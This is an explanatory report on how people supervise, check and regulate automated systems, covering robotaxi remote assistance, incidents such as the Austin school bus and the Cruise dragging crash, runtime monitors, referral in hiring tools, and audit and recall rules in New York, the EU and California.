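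Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standalone feature in the United States and Canada in January 2026, Electrek (2026) reports, and buyers who want automated steering now have to pay for FSD. The change followed a ruling that Tesla's marketing was misleading. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that the company no longer uses the name "Autopilot" in its marketing in California. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

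The supervision problem continued after Tesla dropped the Autopilot name, because FSD also needs a driver who watches the road, and it handles more of the driving. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The records list one of the two systems as engaged, which doesn't establish that it caused the crash. Redactions also limit what the public can learn about the actions of the driver or the software.

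### What remote staff see and decide

Remote assistance usually begins when a driverless car's software can't determine something, such as whether a lane is closed. The car slows or stops and sends a remote worker a question with live video. The worker checks the video and picks an answer or suggests a path, and the software then does the driving. In a 2024 description of its service, Waymo said its cars do not rely solely on the worker's input and stay in control throughout.

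Remote driving is different because a person at a distance steers and brakes the car directly. The car keeps moving during any delay in the connection, so the remote driver sees it behind its real position. At 10 mph, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes that gap about 1.3 metres. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed a crash report classifying an incident involving a Model Y as a remote operator collision.

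A slow answer from remote staff is safe as long as the car can wait where it is, but it becomes a problem if the car has stopped in a junction or in front of a fire engine. A wrong answer is more dangerous than a slow one because it can make a car move when it was right to stop.

### The school bus in Austin

That happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from video.

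An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

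The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer or how long the answer took. But the order of events strongly suggests that the answer contributed, because the taxi had stopped correctly and started moving again only after the agent wrongly told it that the signals were off. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

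The agent's mistake can't explain the whole pattern, though. Austin's school district has counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses, according to School Bus Fleet, and this one came after a recall meant to prevent them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November.

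The software's response to the answer matters as much as the answer itself. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are on at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

Even if a reliable agent answered "No", there would still be an 11% chance that children were boarding, and no sensible rule would let a car pass a bus at that risk. A second agent who independently answered "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. The second answer would lower the risk much less if both agents were looking at the same blurred image, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

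A wrong "No" may also send the car towards a child, which is much worse than a wrong "Yes" that holds it behind a bus for another minute. A company could reasonably let one worker's answer keep a car waiting but require more than that to make it go.

### How many people answer the questions

School Bus Fleet reports that operators have disclosed little about their remote staff and that a Senate investigation has raised new concerns about how companies use them. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that workers settled many requests in seconds.

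If each agent handles one car at a time, 70 agents can help at most 2.3% of a fleet of 3,000 cars at once. That is enough if requests are rare and spread out, but cars that run the same software tend to need help for the same reasons at the same time. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a burst of requests for confirmation, and the company said that the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. If 5% of the fleet needed help at once, there would be 70 agents for 150 cars.

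An average response time would hide the longest waits, which come when many cars are stuck together. A more useful disclosure would include response times for the slowest 1% of answers and the share of answers that were wrong. The error rate is harder to get because someone has to check the answers against what was on the road.

### Designs that would help people step in

A supervising driver meets some of the conditions for a useful review better than most recruiters do. The driver can see the road without relying on the software and can override it immediately by braking. Supervision tends to fail because the driver doesn't notice the problem or notices it too late to act.

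Stricter cameras only partly address the first failure. Carmakers could also block the system on roads it can't handle. Tesla designed Autopilot's basic steering for highways without junctions, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, and in the recall Tesla made the system demand more attention near traffic lights and stop signs. In July 2023 a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning lorry in Warrenton, Virginia, and someone died. NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time. A map-based block might have prevented that crash even if the driver wasn't paying attention, though it would annoy drivers who use the system carefully. Steering that yields to the driver's hands and then resumes, as in the other makers' cars, would address the accidental overrides.

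A Level 3 car clearly prompts its driver to take over, but the driver may have no idea what is happening on the road at that moment. More notice helps, but some people need over 20 seconds, so the car must also be able to stop safely if nobody responds.

Remote workers usually have enough time, but they see the scene through the car's cameras, and a yes-or-no question directs them to one detail. Waymo could ask them to describe what the bus is doing, and have the software keep the car stopped as long as the car's cameras detect an extended stop arm. It could also mix in recorded scenes with known answers, as airport security managers do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. That would measure how often workers are wrong and make dangerous cases less rare for them. Carmakers can't safely do the same for drivers, because a staged failure on the road could cause a crash.

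## Automatic checks and fallback manoeuvres

A remote worker can't make an emergency stop for a car, and a driver who has looked away may brake too late. Developers therefore build automatic checks into the car, along with a fallback for when the system can't continue normally. Many of these checks rely on the same perception whose errors they are meant to catch, so an error in perception can make the check fail too.

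### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, in case one fails. Two components are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Suppose a car has two sensors that each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

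Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as mud across the front of the car. Engineers often use a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model, where p is each sensor's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause:

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the probability of a joint miss is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher than with independent sensors. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the shared cause, so adding another sensor with the same weakness hardly helps.

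| Sensors | Chance that all of them miss an object |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two, with 5% of misses shared | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three, with the same 5% shared by all | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two, with 1% of misses shared | 1 in 91,000 |

A developer can easily overlook the problem. A few thousand test objects are enough to estimate each sensor's miss rate, and the developer may multiply the two rates to estimate how often both sensors miss the same object. If joint misses actually occur once in 20,000 objects, the developer would have to test about 60,000 objects to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

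### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Several cameras give a car some redundancy, because the others still work if one fails. But low sun or fog can affect more than one at once. Waymo adds radar and lidar, which fail for partly different reasons. Radar works well in fog, and lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark.

Tesla also has a serious argument for relying on cameras alone. Road signs, signals and lane markings are designed for human eyes, and only cameras can read most of them. Musk has also argued that when radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose which to use, and it can choose wrongly. The arithmetic partly supports him. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an object will rarely miss one, but it will brake for both sensors' false alarms. A car that waits for both to agree will have fewer false alarms than a car with one sensor, but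 it will miss nearly twice as many objects, about one in 500.

Extra sensors also can't correct a mistake in the software that uses them. The lidar, radar and cameras on Uber's test vehicle in Tempe didn't help once its software had mislabelled the pedestrian.

Still, the case for using several kinds of sensor is stronger in glare and fog. Disagreement between radar and cameras is a reason to slow down, and a car with only cameras never gets that warning. Comparing the same cars with and without radar would give the best evidence. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for any tests in poor visibility from before and after it dropped radar, and for the distances at which its sensors detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, none of which is public.

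### What a car can check while it drives

A runtime monitor is software that watches the driving system as it operates. It collects signals from components, compares them with expected values or with each other, and records a fault if a mismatch lasts too long. It then triggers a response based on how serious the fault is. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, used five levels, according to documents it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

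| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor, with no hazard | Keep working and get serviced later |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Driving performance at risk | Pull over at the roadside |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system lost | Slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Main driving system lost completely | Stop quickly in the lane |

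The car does less when a fault is more serious. This is sensible, but it works only if the monitor detects the fault and rates its severity correctly. A monitor can detect a dead camera or a wheel turning at the wrong speed. But if the software labels a man beside a van as a bollard, the monitor records no fault, because every camera and processor is working.

Another check compares the car's situation with its operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for driverless cars, requires makers to certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside this domain. The software checks the car's position against a map, and compares the road type, speed, time and weather with what the domain allows. If any of these is outside the domain, the car has to stop safely.

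A broadly defined domain makes this check less strict. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits and times of day within the mapped area, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. In the example of the man beside the van, the street and weather are both permitted, so the car would pass the check. A car entering a closed lane on a permitted freeway would also pass, unless the software recognised the closure.

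Limiting where a self-driving car operates can prevent errors that its perception system would miss. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo kept its cars off highways after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May 2026. Its November pause covered all five areas where it had allowed freeway driving, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A car can obey such a restriction using only its position on the map, without recognising cones. However, the restriction also keeps the car off every freeway it could have driven on safely.

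A safety envelope checks the planned movement instead. The best-known one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It turns rules such as "don't hit the car in front" into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

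Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes at b₂ while the car behind accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b₁. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take two cars travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b₁ = 5 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². The distance is:

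10 + 0.4 + 46.2 − 25 ≈ 32 metres

If the gap falls below 32 metres, RSS requires the car behind to brake until the gap is safe again. Engineers can inspect this rule and prove what follows from it, which they can't do with a neural network's judgement. But they have to choose the values the rule uses, including how hard each car is assumed to brake. If they assume that the car behind brakes very weakly and the car in front brakes very hard, the car behind leaves a gap so large that other drivers keep cutting into it.

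RSS also needs correct speeds and positions, because it can reject a dangerous plan but can't correct errors in the software's picture of the road. If the vehicle ahead is stationary but the software estimates its speed at 20 m/s, RSS still sets the minimum gap at 32 metres, when the car needs 57. If the software misses the vehicle altogether, RSS has no distance to calculate. RSS has a similar rule for sideways gaps, based on how quickly the other party could move across. If the software labels the man as a bollard, which can't move, RSS would let the car pass much closer to him than it should.

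When one of these checks fails, a driverless car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The software picks a stopping place, plans a path to it, stops and usually contacts remote staff. The place might be a parking space, the outermost lane or the car's current lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the definition doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible. Unless the car stops where it is, it also needs working perception to reach the stopping place.

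### When a model declines to decide

A model can also abstain from uncertain cases and refer them to a person. In the simplest version, the model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the model's coverage (the share of cases it decides) and usually its error rate on those cases. The table shows how this might work for an invented screening tool that would misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants if it decided every case.

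| Confidence required | Files the tool decides | Errors among them | Files referred | Errors the tool would have made on referred files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 | – |
| 0.7 | 800 | 48 (6%) | 200 | 52 (26%) |
| 0.9 | 500 | 15 (3%) | 500 | 85 (17%) |

At five minutes a file, recruiters would spend about 17 hours on referred files with the 0.7 threshold and about 42 with the 0.9 threshold. Referral reduces errors only if recruiters misjudge fewer of these files than the tool would have, which at the 0.7 threshold means fewer than 26%. The referred files are the difficult ones, so the employer can't assume recruiters will be as accurate as usual.

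The method works well in image recognition, where researchers know the right answers. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed that a classifier could answer almost 60% of cases on a standard set of photographs with an error rate of at most 2%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The guarantee holds only for photographs like those used to set the threshold. Employers rarely have right answers to test against, so they would struggle to set a threshold.

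Evidence from hiring is thin. In Castleman and colleagues' test of CV pairs, the median model failed mostly by refusing to choose. If a model like that failed on ten of every 100 pairs, it would refuse about nine, which would go to a recruiter, and answer fewer than one wrongly. But the researchers didn't have recruiters judge the pairs that the models refused.

Checks that look for disagreement between outputs miss errors that a model repeats or that two models share. An employer could run a model several times and refer any CV with mixed results to a person, but this would not have caught the underqualified software engineer whom MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every time in Roy and colleagues' test. Asking a second model would catch some errors, but nobody would review a CV that both models wrongly rejected.

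Abstention can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. In 2021 Erik Jones and colleagues found that it could do this while raising a model's average accuracy, and that accuracy for some groups fell as the model declined more cases. This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue, because it may be most confident about the people it misjudges. At the hospital, the title "office coordinator" could be such a clue.

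A referral rule could use something other than confidence. The hospital could refer any applicant whose job title was rare in the tool's training data, or whose score changed a lot when the software reformatted the CV. The first rule might well have sent the office coordinator's file to a recruiter. The second could take up a lot of recruiters' time, because Chen and Xiao found that changes in presentation altered at least 28% of comparisons between candidates. The hospital could save time by letting the tool invite people automatically and referring only the applicants it would reject, since a mistaken rejection does the applicant the most harm.

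### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives Exponent's times, counted from when the Cruise car hit her.

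| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state |
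| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a human driver probably couldn't have. But it also calculated that the car would have missed her if it had ordered braking the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was crossing its lane. The car did so because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

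The dragging is much harder to excuse, and the fallback manoeuvre caused it. The software correctly detected a collision, then used the object tracking from just before impact to determine where the car had been hit. By that point the woman was so close to the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

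After a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so its trouble classifying the pedestrian made no difference. But it had no equally cautious default for her location. The software should have treated anyone the car had just hit as possibly underneath it until there was evidence that they weren't.

The car had some of that evidence. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The software located the impact from lidar-based tracking, so the fallback didn't use the redundancy the camera provided.

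A runtime monitor ended the dragging without detecting the pedestrian. Her body slowed the left rear wheel, and the difference between its speed and that of the other wheels eventually triggered a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors were useful because they didn't depend on perception. But the car took three seconds to stop from a speed of at most 7.7 mph, when hard braking would have taken about half a second.

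Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction that contributed to the crash, so a monitor that checks only for malfunctions would have found none before the car started dragging the pedestrian.

Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suspects that Cruise designed it to move quickly because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a scraped bumper, but the software waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before moving again. Waiting a minute on a street with a 25 mph limit would have done little harm compared with the risk to someone under the car.

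Cruise's handling of the crash also made the fallback hard for outsiders to check. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that staff meant to reveal it by playing the full video, but they didn't mention it aloud, and poor internet connections disrupted several of the meetings. It found no proof that employees had intended to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise paid for both reports and supplied most of the evidence, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. Their findings about the fallback are credible partly because they are so damaging to Cruise.

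### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Many of Waymo's cars failed to move when they needed to. Cruise's car had made the opposite error in the same city two years earlier, moving when it should have stayed still.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, which is a form of abstention. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). From about 5 p.m., however, cars sent many more requests than usual and waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

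Abstention works only if uncertain cases arrive at a rate people can handle, and even a small overload causes long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 questions a minute. Most cars get a quick answer if 18 questions arrive each minute. But if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new question takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

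Waymo (2026) told California's passenger transport regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, describes the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo also says that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops.

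The 96% figure is a poor measure of the harm, because a two-minute stop and a 50-minute stop both count as resolved if the car eventually drives on. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters had to move one at the burning substation. Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

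Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The same surge had overwhelmed the hotline, which officials needed to get the cars moved. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly either, since reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, observes that some cars also blocked one another. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

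SFMTA acknowledges that it can't use its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, which would have slowed traffic anyway. It also says its staff had more urgent work than recording stopped cars, so the count is probably too low. Regardless of the totals, in each of the ambulance and fire cases a car put other people at risk by making a stop that was safe by the car's own criteria.

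Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as an early precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages. They stopped working when more cars sent requests at once. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but they also mean fewer human checks at dark junctions. Waymo would need to show that its cars cross these junctions safely without those checks.

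### How to test a fallback

Ordinary road testing rarely triggers a fallback manoeuvre. California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing before a company can deploy most kinds of driverless car. At the crash rate for human drivers that Waymo uses for comparison, a serious-injury crash happens about once every 4.7 million miles, so 50,000 miles would have only about a 1% chance of including one. A citywide power cut is also unlikely during testing.

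Developers therefore have to create the failures on purpose. In a simulator, Cruise could have placed a person under the car, reported the impact as being on the wrong side and mislabelled the edge of the lane, then checked whether the car moved. Waymo could have simulated hundreds of cars asking for help at once while remote staff answered slowly or not at all. Such tests cover only the failures that developers think to include, and Cruise employees called their crash an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened.

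Outsiders can add to the list. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city on paper and, where needed, on the road. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. Waymo told the state regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator's current rule-making needed to address, partly because Waymo had already identified improvements. The city has the better argument, because the same hotline had already failed in June 2025, when city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to it without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message, and it failed again in December.

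California has since approved rules, in April 2026, that require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. During the power cut, the city first told companies to avoid one fire at 5:32 p.m., and at 5:53 p.m. a dispatcher was still on hold about the Waymo car blocking the street. A rehearsal could show whether a company now meets both limits if it involves as many cars as the company has on the road and includes calls to the hotline while remote staff are already busy.

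## Audits of hiring tools and recalls of driving software

Once a system is in use, regulators rely mainly on audits to find faults in hiring tools, and on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find and fix faults in driving software. An audit compares outcomes at set intervals, whether or not anyone has complained, while a recall starts only after someone has noticed a defect.

### Adverse impact and validity

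An audit for adverse impact compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, so it requires only each applicant's group and result. A validation study tests whether the people the tool scores highly do the job better, which requires evidence about their work.

US federal agencies adopted the usual test for adverse impact in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group:

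impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group that is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 80 men and 60 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 48 of the men (60%) and 24 of the women (40%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, so the tool fails. It would have needed to select at least 29 women to pass.

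The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If the tool had no underlying preference, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. With a quarter as many applicants (12 of 20 men and 6 of 15 women selected), the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would produce such a gap about 24% of the time. In a very large pool, a tool can pass despite a real difference. If it selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, its ratio would be 0.9, but chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap.

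High selection rates can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84, but the tool rejects women four times as often as men. The Guidelines address some of these problems by treating smaller differences as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

If the employer replaced the tool with a coin toss for each applicant, it would select on average 40 of the 80 men and 30 of the 60 women, so the ratio of their selection rates would be 1. With groups this small, the coin toss would fail the ratio test by chance in about one hiring round in five. It would pass in the others, even though it can't predict who can do the job. In the earlier example with 100 suitable people among 1,000 applicants, the screening tool passed 170 people, 80 of them suitable. A random selection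 of 170 would include about 17 suitable people.

The Guidelines don't require an employer to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact, so an employer could select applicants by coin toss for years without having to show that it works. A test that predicts performance well can still have an adverse impact. For example, a fire service that tests whether applicants can carry heavy equipment will probably select fewer women. US law allows such a test if it is job-related and necessary for the business, unless the employer refuses an equally good alternative with less adverse impact. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on adverse impact, but applicants can still sue.

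The most direct validation study scores all applicants, hires some without using the scores, and compares the scores with job performance months later. Few employers will hire people they expect to be bad at the job, so most studies include only people who scored well enough to get in. This makes a good tool look worse than it is. If r is the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is:

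r(hired) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, the study would find a correlation of about 0.28. With only 50 people hired, the plausible range would be from about zero to 0.5, so the employer could barely distinguish a useful tool from a coin flip. Calculating an impact ratio is much easier, which helps explain why lawmakers have required audits more readily than validation.

### New York City's Local Law 144

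New York City began enforcing the best-known audit law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the audit date, data source, number of applicants, selection rates, and impact ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

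The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, so it wouldn't have required an audit to test for the age limits alleged in the iTutorGroup case.

This law also sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 to publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio might help a rejected applicant use them.

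For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. The median may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the hospital, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio at the median is 1. But if the recruiters open only the files of the top 100 applicants, and those are 70 men and 30 women, the ratio at the real cutoff is 0.43.

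Many tools are outside the law because it covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If a recruiter says the score is one of several equally important factors, the tool isn't covered. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool qualifies, and recruiters can underestimate how much it influences them. The law also excludes software, like Jobindex's, that searches a CV database for people who haven't applied.

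Few employers appear to post the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used a covered tool. Outsiders can't tell which ones did, so a missing audit report is equally weak evidence of violation and compliance.

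The New York State Comptroller's office audited New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misrouted three quarters of them.

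Even a well-run helpline would receive few complaints, because applicants who never get a notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Employers who ignore the law completely are therefore the least likely to be reported. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

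### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers more of the process than Local Law 144. It treats software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The developer must manage the tool's risks, check its training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. This comes closer to requiring validation than New York's law does, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A developer could still measure accuracy by how often the tool agrees with past recruiters, whose mistakes it may repeat.

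The developer must also design the tool so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act mentions over-reliance, which it calls automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

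The Act deals most directly with one of the five conditions for a useful review of a score, the reviewer's power to change the outcome. It doesn't specify how long a recruiter must spend on a file or require anyone to open a sample of the files below the cutoff. An employer could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer who never sees the office coordinator's application.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. Private employers' tools already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve a tool before its release.

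From that date, developers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a developer might have to report a tool that illegally discriminates even if it injures nobody. A developer whose tool breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act doesn't make employers reopen applications the tool has already rejected.

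### Approval and self-certification on the road

US carmakers also certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. No federal standard tests whether an automated driving system recognises a school bus or stays out of a closed lane, and NHTSA doesn't approve a system before its release. In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it.

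To run driverless cars in California, a company must apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and describe the conditions in which the cars will operate, according to CPUC (2026), the state commission that regulates passenger services. The DMV issues a permit if it has the required information and certifications and is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The company needs further approval for certain changes, such as a larger service area, but not necessarily for a software release that changes how the cars behave within the approved area.

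A regulator can ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a general claim into smaller ones that engineers can test. For example, the claim "the car will stay stopped for a school bus" depends on at least four others:

1. The car detects the bus.
2. It recognises the flashing lights or the stop arm.
3. The planning software keeps the car stopped until both are off.
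4. Remote staff can't easily release the car by mistake.

Thousands of labelled images could support the first two claims and still leave the third untested. The company also has to update the argument when the software changes, because a new release can make old evidence irrelevant. A reviewer can look for such gaps, but the company writes the case and supplies most of the evidence, so the case will omit any hazard the company hasn't thought of.

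Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports that the state's draft rules of December 2025 would have required safety cases and allowed the DMV to consult outside experts about them. They would also have replaced companies' annual reports on disengagements (when a test car leaves automated mode) with reports on driving-system failures. Companies testing driverless cars would have filed these monthly, and companies with a deployment permit would have filed them quarterly. The DMV revised the text again in January 2026, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules announced that April include stronger safety criteria for permits and broader data reporting.

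### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

The federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly learns about problems after driving software is released. Its Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. They must report the most serious crashes within five days. After a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

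The order covers only crashes, so a car that illegally drives past a line of children without hitting anyone need not be reported, however often this happens. NHTSA has to learn of such cases from complaints, news reports or the company.

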